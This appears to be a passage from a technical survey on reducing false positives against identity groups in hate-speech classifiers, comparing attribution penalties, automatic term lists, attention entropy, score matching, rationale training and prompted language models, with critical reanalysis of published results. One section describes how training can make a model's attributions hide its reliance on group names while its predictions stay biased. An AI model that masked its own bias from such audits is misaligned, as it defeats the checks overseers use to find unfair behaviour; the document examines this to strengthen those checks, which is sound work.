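| Cross-entropy | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| Order loss | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Four of the five formulas increased the differences between groups on all three datasets, and the fifth reduced them. The targets probably explain much of the increase. Kennedy and colleagues penalized only the listed words, whereas *ER-Test* gave listed words a target of 0 and all other words a target of 1. Under those targets, words such as "the" and "yesterday" should matter as much to the classifier as a threat.

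The scale of the attributions may have caused another problem. The researchers multiplied each attribution by 100 and converted it to a number between 0 and 1, so an attribution of zero became 0.5. If the attributions kept their signs, training towards a target of 0 would push an identity term to count against the correct label rather than have no effect. In a harmless post the correct label is "not hateful", so the penalty would reinforce the original fault of treating the term as a sign of hate.

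Order loss avoids both problems because it has no fixed targets. It adds

Σ (min(r(t) / r_max − 1, 0))²

over all unlisted words t, where r(t) is the converted attribution of word t and r_max is the highest one among the listed words. If r_max is 0.5, an unlisted word at 0.4 adds 0.04 and one at 0.6 adds nothing. The network only has to give each unlisted word at least as much weight as the most influential identity term. Accuracy on Stormfront was about the same with every formula, between 89.2% and 89.6%, so it gave no hint of these differences. The results come from three runs per formula, and for order loss on HatEval the standard deviation was as large as the mean.

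Later training can undo part of the benefit. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier with the penalty on Stormfront and then fine-tuned it on Gab without one. The difference on Gab posts was 42.7, compared with 46.4 for an ordinary classifier and 29.3 when they applied the penalty during the Gab training. When they went from Gab to Stormfront, the difference was 18.0, compared with 18.1 for an ordinary classifier, so no benefit remained on real posts. A team that regularly updates its classifier with new data would need to apply the penalty each time to keep the full benefit.

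### When a penalty hides reliance on a name

A low attribution may mean that the model has stopped relying on an identity term, or that the attribution method no longer detects the reliance. In 2020, Dimanov and colleagues, Slack and colleagues, and Pruthi and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately train a model to make sensitive features look unimportant while its predictions remain biased. Explanation regularization is not intended to hide bias, but its loss contains a similar term, and training may reduce that term by hiding the reliance instead of removing it.

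With occlusion, for example, the network can lower an attribution by changing its response to the masked sentence. Suppose "My Muslim friends hate rain" has a hate probability of 0.7, and both the masked version and the version with "Christian" have 0.3, so the attribution of "Muslim" is 0.4. The network could bring the attribution to zero by raising the masked version to 0.7, but the harmless original would still score 0.7. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would reveal the problem, because the probability would still drop to 0.3.

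Listing both groups makes this much harder. If "Christian" is also on the list, its attribution in the example becomes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is also penalized. Both attributions can be zero only if both sentences have the same score as the masked one, and therefore as each other. This is another reason to include majority groups. This argument holds for plain occlusion but not for SOC, whose average over sampled contexts can be zero while individual sentences still differ in score.

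Wang and colleagues trained penalized BERT classifiers for race. In these models, the correlation between the attributions of group names and individual unfairness fell sharply when the attributions came from attention, but persisted when they came from occlusion. It also fell for integrated gradients when the penalty acted on a gradient method, but changed little or rose for the L2 versions of the simpler gradient methods.

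This answers part of the objection, because in classifiers trained for fairness with these penalties, at least one attribution method still picks out the more biased predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Dimanov and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they considered only the size of attributions, not their relationship to fairness. But nobody in the newer experiment was trying to make the attributions misleading. A correlation within one classifier also doesn't measure its overall bias. The correlation can be high even if all the predictions are nearly fair, and low even if all are similarly unfair.

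Average attributions are a poor way to compare classifiers. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each network, one ordinary and six trained with other remedies, by the average size of group names' attributions on validation comments. They compared this with a ranking by individual unfairness on the test set. The validation sets had 500 comments for race or gender and 200 for religion. As a baseline, they also ranked the classifiers by individual unfairness on the validation comments.

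No attribution method consistently matched the baseline of swapping names on a few hundred comments, either in ordering the classifiers by fairness or in finding the fairest one. Some did well in individual cases, such as the L2 norm of the gradient for race and religion in BERT. The baseline is therefore more reliable, and it takes less computation than many attribution methods. Differences in attributions between groups predicted the gaps in accuracy, false positives and false negatives in the test results no better than chance.

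Wang and colleagues think the remedies change how attributions behave, so the same value can mean different things in two classifiers. A drop in the average attribution of "Muslim" from 0.3 to 0.05 shows that the penalty is working as programmed, but not that the new classifier is fairer than one that was trained on different data and has an average attribution of 0.1.

### Checks to run

Attributions, individual unfairness and error gaps can all move in different directions, so a practitioner needs to measure each of them, starting with the error rates:

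1. Compute the false positive and false negative rates of every group before and after training with the penalty, at equal recall. Include harmless texts that mention no group, to detect a fault that affects all groups equally.
2. Choose the pairs of groups to compare in advance, and keep the sign of the difference. A signed difference shows which group is worse off, and noise doesn't inflate it on average as it does an absolute gap. With false positive rates around 10%, a margin of 2 points either way takes about 1,700 harmless texts per group, and a margin of 1 point takes about 6,900.
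3. Train each version at least three times and report the spread. The ordinary BERT classifier for race had a false positive gap of 0.50 points in one of the published tables and 1.04 in another.
4. Swap the group names in real comments and record how often the decision changes and in which direction. The shared templates that Wang and Song used can supplement this test.
5. Inspect the classifier with an attribution method that the penalty didn't use. Occlusion is a good choice after a penalty on attention or gradients.

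The swap test and the false positive gap on real comments are most informative together.

| Effect of swapping names | False positive gap | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The name still affects the score | Look for missing word forms and majority groups on the list, then try a stronger penalty |
| Large | Small | The name and the other words offset each other | Test on other topics, where the balance may be different |
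| Small | Large | The groups' comments or labels differ | Read the false positives, correct wrong labels and add harmless examples of the kind the classifier gets wrong |
| Small | Small | Neither test has found a problem | Check missed hate speech for each group |

When swapping group names has little effect but the gap between groups is large, increasing the penalty strength α would mainly reduce accuracy, because the names have already lost most of their influence. Reading a hundred false positives from each group is usually more useful, since it shows whether the errors come from heated topics, quotations, dialect or wrong labels.

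## Incomplete lists and methods that find the terms themselves

A penalty on "gay" and "Muslim" may do nothing for a group the designer forgot to list, but experimental results conflict on how much this matters. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, deleting two words from the list removed nearly all the benefit of the penalty for a classifier. Yet when Wang and colleagues cut a list of several hundred words to five pronouns, the penalty worked almost as well as before.

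### Two missing words

The first of these experiments used 4,000 English tweets for training, 45% of them misogynous, and 1,000 for testing. The researchers trained BERT with the SOC penalty applied to the terms in the Gab list, then repeated the training with "woman" and "women" removed from the list. They measured bias on 1,464 template sentences about women, half of them hateful. The table shows averages over ten training runs. Its last row gives the results for a method that doesn't use a list, explained below.

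| Classifier | Templates: subgroup AUC | Templates: BPSN AUC | Real tweets: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0% | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| SOC, Gab list | 78.1% | 76.6% | 60.5% |
| SOC, "woman" and "women" missing | 68.6% | 67.4% | 43.7% |
| Spread-out attention, no list | 80.1% | 75.2% | 70.8% |

With the two words missing, subgroup AUC fell below that of ordinary BERT, which has no penalty. But subgroup AUC is a poor measure of how much a term raises the score, because adding the same amount to the score of every sentence with that term leaves their order unchanged. BPSN AUC, which compares harmless sentences about one term with hateful sentences about others, stayed slightly above BERT's, so by that measure the shorter list was of little use but did no harm.

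Even the BPSN figure doesn't isolate false positives here. Every term fills the same frames, so averaging BPSN AUC over the terms compares each hateful sentence about one term with each harmless sentence about another. Averaging BNSP AUC, the counterpart for missed hate, makes the same comparisons, and the two published columns are identical for this dataset.

The classifier's F1 on real tweets fell to 43.7%, whereas flagging every tweet would have scored about 63%. Something other than the two missing words probably went wrong in training, because deleting words from the list weakens the penalty and should have made the classifier more like ordinary BERT. The researchers kept the settings that Kennedy and colleagues had chosen for different data.

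The results also varied a lot between runs. The researchers report a standard deviation of 37% for SOC and 13% for their own method, but don't say which score these figures refer to. With ten runs each, a 9.5-point drop in subgroup AUC is clearly more than chance only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 11 points.

Finally, even the full Gab list includes only two of the twelve words used in the test templates. It has "woman" and "women" but lacks the other ten, such as "girl", "wife" and "she". If the two listed words had started near the average and reached a perfect score, the average over all twelve would have risen by less than 5 points. It rose by 7, so unless the rise was chance, penalizing two words also improved the results for some of the other ten.

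### A translated list and a wider range of groups

The researchers also translated the Gab list into Italian with Google Translate and trained a classifier on 5,000 Italian posts. Subgroup AUC on Italian templates was 45.5% with the penalty and 47.3% without it. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing, so we can't tell from the templates whether the translation was at fault. On real posts, the penalty lowered F1 from 83.6% to 81.7%. A translated list may well be inadequate, but this experiment is weak evidence of that.

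The third dataset contains 5,082 English tweets about many groups, 88% of them labelled hateful. On it, the SOC penalty did worse than no penalty, with a subgroup AUC of 56.2% against 69.4%. The researchers tested the penalty on the templates of Dixon and colleagues, which contain 50 terms, only nine of which are on the Gab list. Poor coverage could explain why the penalty failed to help, but not why it made the ranking worse. The ranking may have worsened because the network had only about 600 harmless tweets from which to learn what harmless context looks like.

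### Rewarding spread-out attention

The method without a list rewards BERT for spreading its attention over the whole text. The idea is that a word is more likely to dominate the prediction if the network builds its representation from few other words. Training works as follows:

1. In each of BERT's twelve layers, the program averages the attention weights over the layer's twelve sets.
2. It takes the exponential of each average and divides by their sum, so that the weights from each word piece again add up to 1.
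3. For each word piece i, it computes the entropy H(i) = −Σ a(i,j) × ln a(i,j), where a(i,j) is the weight that piece i gives to piece j. Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal.
4. It averages the entropies of all the pieces in the text.
5. It adds up these averages over the layers, multiplies the sum by α and subtracts the result from the classification loss.

The loss is therefore

L = L′ − α × Σ H(layer)

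and the program needs no attributions. Because the reward applies to every word, it can also affect slurs and group names that nobody thought of.

The second step makes the reward weak. In a text of 30 pieces, perfectly even attention has an entropy of 3.40. Attention to a single piece has an entropy of 0 without the second step and 3.37 with it. The researchers set α to 0.01, so going from one extreme to the other in all twelve layers changes the loss by less than 0.004, about a hundredth of a typical classification loss.

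The researchers trained ordinary BERT until its validation loss had not improved for five passes through the data, but they trained the new method for 20 passes without early stopping, after searching for the best α and number of passes. These differences may explain some of the improvement. Ordinary BERT trained for 20 passes would be a fairer baseline.

The method had the highest subgroup AUC on all three datasets, but this didn't always mean fewer false positives. Judging by the published F1 scores, the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged stayed at about 56 to 57% on English templates, while recall rose from 75% to 86%. On real English tweets, the false positive rate fell from about 37% to 34%. On the templates for many groups, it rose from about 26% to 93%, even though subgroup AUC improved from 69.4% to 74.3%. These estimates are rough because they treat averages over ten runs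 as the results of a single classifier, but the rise from 26% to 93% is too large for that to explain. A site would need a much higher threshold to benefit from the better ranking.

The method is cheaper than SOC. Ten runs took 22 hours on average, compared with 72 for SOC and 7 for ordinary BERT.

Attention entropy can also suggest words for a list. The researchers ran an ordinary fine-tuned classifier over its training data and averaged each word's entropy. The ten words with the lowest entropy in the English misogyny data include "girls", but also "shut", "stupid" and "trying". In the data on many groups, most of the lowest-entropy words are slurs. The researchers advise against building a model from these words alone, and a designer looking for neutral group names would find few among them.

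Wang and colleagues later tested the attention method on BERT and RoBERTa, with mixed results. Their four classifiers and three group comparisons give 12 cases per dataset. The table shows the number of cases in which each measure improved over ordinary training.

| Measure | Civil Comments | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Individual unfairness | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| False positive gap | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
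| False negative gap | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The false positive gap shrank in 11 of 24 cases, about what one would expect if the method had no effect. Individual unfairness for religion fell with all four classifiers on Jigsaw but rose with all four on Civil Comments.

### Five pronouns instead of 444 words

To test short lists, Wang and colleagues penalized only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", then measured gender bias on Civil Comments with the full vocabulary of 222 words per gender. Fairness improved slightly less than with the full list, and the classifiers kept more of their accuracy, so a shorter list may simply act like a weaker penalty.

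This seems to contradict the misogyny experiment, but the two short lists differ. The pronoun list left out most of the words for a group, but the pronouns it kept refer to both of the groups being compared and are among the most common words in English. The Gab list without "woman" and "women" had none of the words in the test.

The data and measures differ too. Ordinary BERT had almost no false positive gap for gender on Civil Comments, so a short list could hardly fail on that measure. The misogyny experiment measured how well classifiers ranked artificial sentences about women, with no comparison to men.

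Wang and colleagues also tried several attribution methods and took fairness into account when choosing the penalty strength, whereas the misogyny experiment used SOC with settings from another dataset. Better tuning could make up for some words missing from the list.

The effect on related words probably matters most. BERT represents words of similar meaning in similar ways, so a penalty on "she" may also reduce the classifier's reliance on "woman". The misogyny results suggest this too, since the penalty on two words apparently improved the classification of sentences containing others. If so, a list can omit some of a group's words with little harm, but omitting the whole group is a serious problem. Neither experiment tested this directly. A good test would list one or two words for each of several groups, leave other groups off the list, and measure false positives separately for listed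 words, unlisted words of the same groups, and groups with no listed words.

### Finding the words during training

In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) used a program to build the list from the classifier's mistakes. They fine-tuned BERT on 22,036 Gab posts in three stages of 1,000 steps each. In the first stage, the network trained normally while the program looked for suspicious words. The second stage added a penalty on those words, and the third removed the penalty.

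Computing SOC for every word in the vocabulary would take too long, so the program first applies a cheap filter, the false positive proportion:

FPP(w) = wrongly flagged texts with w / all texts with w

It checks this figure every 50 steps. A word becomes a candidate when its FPP is above 65% in at least seven of the last ten checks. This leaves about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

The second test is necessary because a word that doesn't cause errors itself can have a high FPP if it usually appears next to one that does. If "neighbourhood" mostly occurred in posts about Muslims, it would appear in the errors that "Muslim" causes. The program therefore computes the SOC attribution of each candidate and keeps only those above 0.45, where the classifier's output ranges from 0 to 1.

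FPP differs from the false positive rate because its denominator includes hateful texts. Suppose a word occurs in 60 hateful posts and 40 harmless ones, and the classifier flags all 100. The false positive rate for that word is 100%, but its FPP is 40%. With a threshold of 65%, the filter excludes this word and any other word for which more than 35% of the posts containing it are hateful. The filter therefore tends to exclude the terms with the most skewed training data, which are often the ones that need correcting.

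The program found 32 words. Twelve are on the manual Gab list, including "Muslim", "Jews", "gay" and "black". The other 20 include "immigrant", "migrants" and "African", but also "Nazi", "racist", "terrorist" and "corrupt". The program missed 13 words on the Gab list, including "women", "transgender" and "homosexual". Cai and colleagues explain that the classifier relied on some of the missed words mainly in posts that really were hateful, so they caused few false positives.

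Including "Nazi" and "racist" makes sense if the aim is to reduce false positives from any cause. As the HateCheck results showed, classifiers often flag text that quotes or condemns hate. But these words can also be evidence of an attack, so a designer should review an automatic list before using it.

The penalty in the second stage is

λ × Σ |ŷ − y| × A(w)²

where y is the human label and ŷ the prediction, both 0 or 1. The factor is zero for correctly classified posts, so the network can rely on "Muslim" when it correctly flags an attack. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty discourages this too. However, the new penalty still applies to hateful posts that the classifier misses, where a larger contribution from the name might have helped.

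The table compares this method with ordinary training and with a penalty on the manually listed terms throughout training. Each row is an average over ten runs. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall and the test set's 264 hateful and 2,491 harmless posts.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 59.2% | 48.6% | 8.9% |
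| Manual list | 37.9% | 55.8% | 44.9% | 9.7% |
| Automatic list, after stage 2 | 43.7% | 51.7% | 47.2% | 7.1% |
| Automatic list, after stage 3 | 45.1% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 6.8% |

The automatic list reduced false positives on ordinary Gab posts by about 52, while the manual list didn't reduce them. With the automatic list, the classifier also missed about 18 more hateful posts, so part of the change may only mean that it had become less likely to flag any post. Cai and colleagues don't compare the classifiers at equal recall. They also don't report false positive rates by group, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

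The average FPP of the listed words fell almost to zero by the end, compared with about 10% for the manual list. The two averages cover different words, so they are not directly comparable. If the averages were computed on the training posts, as the description suggests, part of the drop may also reflect the network learning the labels of those posts.

### Side effects on similar words

Cai and colleagues also examined how the penalty affects words outside the list. They raised both thresholds until only six words remained on the list: "Muslims", "Islam", "Jews", "communist", "racist" and "homo". They tracked the attributions of six unlisted words during training. The attributions of "Muslim", "Islamic" and "Jewish", which BERT represents much like several of the listed words, rose and fell closely with those of the listed words. The link was weaker for "black", "homosexuality" and "race".

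Many attributions change together as a network learns, so correlation during training doesn't prove that the penalty caused these changes. But the pattern is consistent with the similarity between the words and with the drops for "mosques" and "Muhammad" in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment. In the main experiment, attributions fell by more than half for manually chosen words that the program had missed, such as "homosexual" and "transgender".

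These side effects help when the similar word is another form of a group's name that the list lacks, but they do harm when it is a slur or other real evidence of hate. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend short lists that leave out words with little effect on the classifier. This advice conflicts with the case for listing majority groups, whose names may have little effect at first. A practitioner can list both majority and minority groups and check whether the attributions of slurs also fall.

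### Updating the list after every pass

Bose and colleagues wanted classifiers to work on a website other than the one that supplied the training data. Their program rebuilds the list after each pass through the training data, using about 1,000 labelled posts from the new site:

1. It computes the average attribution of every word in the training texts and keeps the 500 words that contribute most to each label, leaving out rare words and words like "the".
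2. It finds the posts from the new site that the classifier wrongly flags, and takes the words with the highest attributions in each.
3. It drops words that also have high attributions in correctly flagged posts, and keeps the rest only if they are among the 500 for "hate".
4. It does the same for missed hateful posts, looking for words that wrongly count as evidence of "not hate".
5. It penalizes the squared attributions of the remaining words during the next pass.

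The fourth step catches words that a ranking of hateful terms would miss. Most of the racist tweets in one dataset had disappeared before Bose and colleagues collected it, so the remaining tweets mostly mentioned race in harmless contexts. The classifier had learned to treat "Chinese" and "Asian" as signs of a harmless post, and the program put both words on the list.

The lists are noisy. One included "Africans", "females" and "feminist", but also "resources" and "move". "Africans" was on this list after the first, third and fifth passes, but not after the second, fourth and sixth. This would happen if the penalty suppressed the word for one pass and the network started relying on it again once it left the list. Keeping words on the list once they are added, as Cai and colleagues do until their second stage ends, would avoid such a cycle.

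Bose and colleagues tested six combinations of training and target datasets, with five runs each, and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. Ordinary BERT averaged 57.3%. The table shows the results for three attribution methods. One of them, scaled attention, multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The fixed list combines the lists from Kennedy and colleagues and from Liu and Avci.

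| Treatment | Scaled attention | Integrated gradients | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, fixed list | 58.8% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Penalty, updated list | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| Penalty, both lists | 59.0% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Masking words on the updated list | 57.8% | 58.2% | 57.8% |

The updated list beat the fixed one by about a point with two of the methods and made no difference with the third. Using both lists gave the best average in every case, so a manual list still seems worth having. The gains are small, and macro-F1 doesn't measure how many harmless mentions of groups the classifier flags or how the groups compare.

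Adapting to a new site with the updated list also lowered average macro-F1 on the original datasets from 71.3% to between 68% and 69%. On the largest dataset, one pass of ordinary training took 4 minutes, while scaled attention took 7, DeepLift 19 and integrated gradients 59.

### Describing a wrong pattern in context

All these methods penalize single words, but sometimes the error comes from how the network combines words. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to describe such errors, showing them posts with colours that marked how much each word contributed to the hate score. In one hateful post that the classifier had missed, "Sweden" contributed too much to the score and "failure" too little. An annotator could note that "failure" describes "Sweden", ask for "failure" to count more and "Sweden" to count as neutral,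 and label the post.

A program translates each description into a logical rule and searches unlabelled posts from the new website for similar cases. Exact matches are rare, so it also accepts words of similar meaning and approximate distances. If a rule allows a distance d₀ between two words and the actual distance d is greater, the match scores

z = max(1 − ¼ × ((d − d₀) / (d₀ + 1))², 0)

For example, if a rule allows a distance of two words and the actual distance is five, the score is 0.75. If a rule has two conditions, the program adds their scores and subtracts 1, so scores of 0.75 and 0.9 give 0.65. The matching posts receive the annotator's label and advice.

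The training loss is

L = L′ + α × (L(attribution) + L(interaction))

The first added loss term pushes the attributions of single words towards the values annotators want. The second does the same for interactions, the extra effect of two words together. In the toy model of occlusion and SOC, an annotator could ask for a small effect from the identity term alone and a large effect from its combination with a demeaning word. Yao and colleagues' method lets annotators specify this directly, whereas SOC only leaves the network free to learn it.

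The researchers adapted four kinds of network to Gab from each of two other datasets, HatEval and Stormfront. People spent 80 minutes describing the faults for HatEval and 94 for Stormfront. F1 on Gab rose in all eight cases, but the differences between identity terms in false positives on templates fell in only five. For BERT, the summed differences fell from 115.6 to 49.0 when it started from HatEval, but rose from 16.0 to 34.6 when it started from Stormfront. Using the advice without the labels in the Stormfront case reduced them to 12.6, so the increase probably came from the new labels rather than the penalty.

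## Other remedies, including prompted language models

Training with an attribution penalty requires a word list, access to the network's weights and a new training run. Some alternatives need less, and others correct a different fault, so the choice depends on what a website's operators control and which errors they most want to avoid.

### Matching scores when the name changes

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, penalize the change in a text's score when another group's name replaces the original one:

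L = L′ + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability, and x′ is a copy of the text x with each listed identity term replaced by another from the list, chosen at random. The program generates one copy per text, so a text with a listed term needs one extra run of the network.

The score-matching penalty and the attribution penalty have different aims. Suppose every name on the list adds 3 to the raw output, so that the classifier wrongly flags harmless mentions of every group. Swapping names changes nothing, so the score-matching penalty is zero, but an attribution penalty would be large. Score matching is mainly a remedy for differences between groups, and nothing in its formula reduces false positives that all groups share.

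Garg and colleagues trained small networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on comments from another forum. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back 12 others. In the table, the swap effect is the average change in probability when one identity term replaces another in harmless comments of up to ten words. The two gaps are average differences between pairs of terms. All figures are averages over ten runs.

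| Training | Swap effect, listed terms | Swap effect, unlisted terms | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.4 points | 8.2 points |
| One placeholder for all terms | 0.000 | 0.090 | 3.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Score matching, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 5.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Score matching, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 3.9 points | 10.4 points |
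| Score matching, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 4.1 points | 11.2 points |

With λ at 1, the false positive gap fell by more than half, but the gap in missed toxic comments grew. The weakest setting reduced the false positive gap by about a third without widening the other, so it looks like the safest choice. Training on swapped copies reduced the swap effect here only to 0.127. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it widened both gaps for race.

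False positives may have fallen partly because scores were lower overall. Garg and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for every classifier, and those whose scores changed little when identity terms were swapped flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the network with λ at 5 missed 83 that the ordinary network had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary network had missed.

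Strong score matching is hardly better than the placeholder on the two error gaps, but it gave two harmless sentences lower toxicity scores. The ordinary network gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. Both sentences scored 0.61 with the placeholder and 0.14 with strong score matching (λ = 5).

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 newly missed comments were of this kind. They tried to protect such cases by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the swap effect on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity terms, and it used that representation in toxic comments too.

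### Training on the words that annotators marked

Researchers can also train a network towards the words it should use. For *HateXplain*, three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose one of the first two labels, annotators highlighted the words that justified it, on average five or six per post. Training then works as follows:

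1. For each word, the program averages the highlights. A word that two of three annotators marked gets a value v of 0.67.
2. It turns these values into target weights, t(j) = exp(v(j)/τ) / Σ exp(v(i)/τ). A small τ concentrates the weight on the highlighted words.
3. In a normal post, every word gets the same target weight.
4. It adds a second loss that grows as the attention weights in BERT's last layer move away from these targets.

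If all three annotators marked "hate" in "I hate every single Muslim" and two marked "Muslim", then with τ at 0.2 the targets are 0.83 for "hate", 0.16 for "Muslim" and less than 0.01 for each of the other words.

For hateful posts, this is almost the reverse of an attribution penalty, because annotators often highlight the group's name. The network should attend to "Muslim" in an attack, but no more than to any other word in a harmless post. The researchers believe bias fell because the highlighted words included group names.

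The table shows their results for BERT and for an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. The last column shows how well attention ranks the highlighted words above the others, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Network | Macro-F1 | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Match with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential network, labels only | 61.4% | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.643 |
| Sequential network, labels and highlights | 62.9% | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.841 |
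| BERT, labels only | 67.4% | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.778 |
| BERT, labels and highlights | 68.7% | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.626 |

BPSN AUC, the score most closely related to false positives, rose for BERT but fell for the sequential network, even though the paper reports improvement on every bias measure. BERT's gain is harder to explain given the last column, which shows that its attention matched the highlights less well after training on them. The sequential network's attention matched them much better, yet its BPSN AUC fell. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs, so changes of about 0.03 could be chance. It also doesn't report false positive rates by group.

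Highlighted data are scarce, and annotators often disagree. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) puts agreement in HateXplain at 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Two experts labelling Brazilian Instagram comments reached 0.75 and 0.62. Researchers must also decide how to merge conflicting highlights. When evaluating a model, *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) counts every word that any annotator marked, so "Muslim" in the example would count as much as "hate".

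Some of HateXplain's labels are doubtful. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier disagreed with the dataset's labels, and found problems in 335 of them. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, so a classifier that flagged them would wrongly be given a false positive. The researchers reviewed only disagreements, so their findings don't show how many of the other labels are wrong.

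A site that moderates posts in other languages has few datasets to choose from. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists highlighted data for Vietnamese, Persian, Brazilian Portuguese, and Tamil-English and Kannada-English mixes, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds Hindi and Telugu. Writing a list of identity terms is much less work than having annotators highlight thousands of posts.

### Removing information about the group

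Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, combined highlights with a second remedy in a method called Fair-REF. A small extra network, the adversary, tries to guess from RoBERTa's internal representation which group a post is about. Training rewards RoBERTa for making this guess harder. The loss is

L = L′ + 0.2 × L(highlights) + 0.5 × L(adversary)

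with the adversary's gradient reversed before it reaches RoBERTa.

They measured whether attributions match human highlights equally well for all groups. The explanation gap in the table is the difference in match between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, with attributions computed by integrated gradients.

| Training | Accuracy | Match with highlights | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
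| RoBERTa | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With highlights | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The gap narrowed mostly because of the adversary, and only a little because of training on highlights. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points in this comparison, but another table in the paper lists plain RoBERTa at 69.2%, which would make the gain 7 points.

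A small explanation gap is no evidence of a small false positive gap. Talukdar and colleagues computed the explanation gap on posts with highlighted words, and annotators highlighted words only in hateful and offensive posts. A classifier could therefore flag every harmless post about Muslims without changing the explanation gap. Fair-REF may suit a site whose moderators read the explanations, but a site that wants fewer wrongly flagged posts would first have to measure false positive rates.

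BiasWipe, which Mamta, Chigrupaatii and Ekbal published in 2024, edits a trained network without retraining it, which requires access to the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the method identifies neurons associated with biased behaviour and prunes or edits them. A neuron that responds to "gay" may also help the classifier recognize attacks on gay people, so it is important to check recall for each group after pruning and before redeploying the classifier.

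### Instructions for prompted models

Many sites now moderate by prompting a general language model instead of fine-tuning a classifier. If the model is closed and the site can only reach it through an interface, the site can change the instructions but cannot apply an attribution penalty, which requires updating the model's weights during training.

Wang and colleagues had three small open models classify comments as toxic or not, without reasoning first. They compared a plain prompt with three variants, which added either a toxic and a harmless example for each group, an instruction to imagine a world without bias about religion, or an instruction not to rely on stereotypes or biases about religion. The table shows the false positive gap for religion on Civil Comments in percentage points, again calculated as the sum of three groups' distances from their mean.

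| Model | Plain prompt | With examples | Imagine no bias | Don't rely on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 36.8 | 6.7 | 32.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1 | 19.3 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 32.3 | 28.6 |

The same sentence removed more than three quarters of the gap in two models but less than a third in Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three. For race, it reduced Qwen3-4B's gap from 7.1 to 4.3 points and left Qwen3-8B's at about 8 points. A prompt that works on one model or version may not work on another, so each needs its own test.

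The instruction can also shift unfairness from false positives to missed toxic comments. On Jigsaw, Qwen3-4B's false positive gap for religion fell from 17.4 to 3.1 points, but its false negative gap rose from 5.9 to 26.7. Llama's false negative gap rose from 8.3 to 36.4. Accuracy rose by 12 points for Qwen3-4B and 22 for Llama, so the models had probably been flagging far too many comments and then flagged fewer of every kind. A model that flags nearly everything misses few toxic comments for any group, so gaps in missed comments appear only when it flags less. The Jigsaw test set is small, so the exact figures are unreliable. On Civil Comments, Qwen3-4B's false negative gap stayed at about 5 points.

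Qwen3-4B prompted with this instruction compares quite well with fine-tuned BERT. On Civil Comments, its false positive gap for religion was similar to BERT's (4.7 points against 5.8) and its false negative gap was much smaller (5.1 against 30.9), but it was less accurate (80.5% against 85.9%). These models date from 2024 and 2025. The four that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 made few errors on HateCheck's harmless sentences, though real posts are harder to classify.

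Asking a model whether it was biased is a poor substitute for measuring the bias. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its predictions on comments about black and white people. Its answer was yes for 86 of 4,000 predictions, and swapping the group's name changed those predictions less than the others. GPT-OSS-120B was a somewhat better judge. The 399 predictions it labeled biased had an average individual unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Splitting the predictions in half by the size of their attributions on group names separated them far more clearly. The half with the largest attributions averaged 5.02 points, and the other half averaged 0.09. Gradient-based attributions require access to the model's weights, but anyone can send a closed model the same comment with a different group name.

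A site could in principle train an open model with an attribution penalty. The program would use the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and mask the names as it does for BERT. Wang and colleagues applied their penalties only to BERT and RoBERTa, so their results don't show whether this would reduce false positives or the gap in a model like Qwen. The site would also have to fine-tune a model it may have chosen because no training was needed.

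### Learned written exceptions

A general instruction to be fair leaves the model to work out which posts deserve an exception. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, use a program called LEDGER to write the exceptions down. It changes neither the model nor the official policy, and adds about ten rules to the prompt:

1. The moderation model labels 240 to 480 posts, using only the policy.
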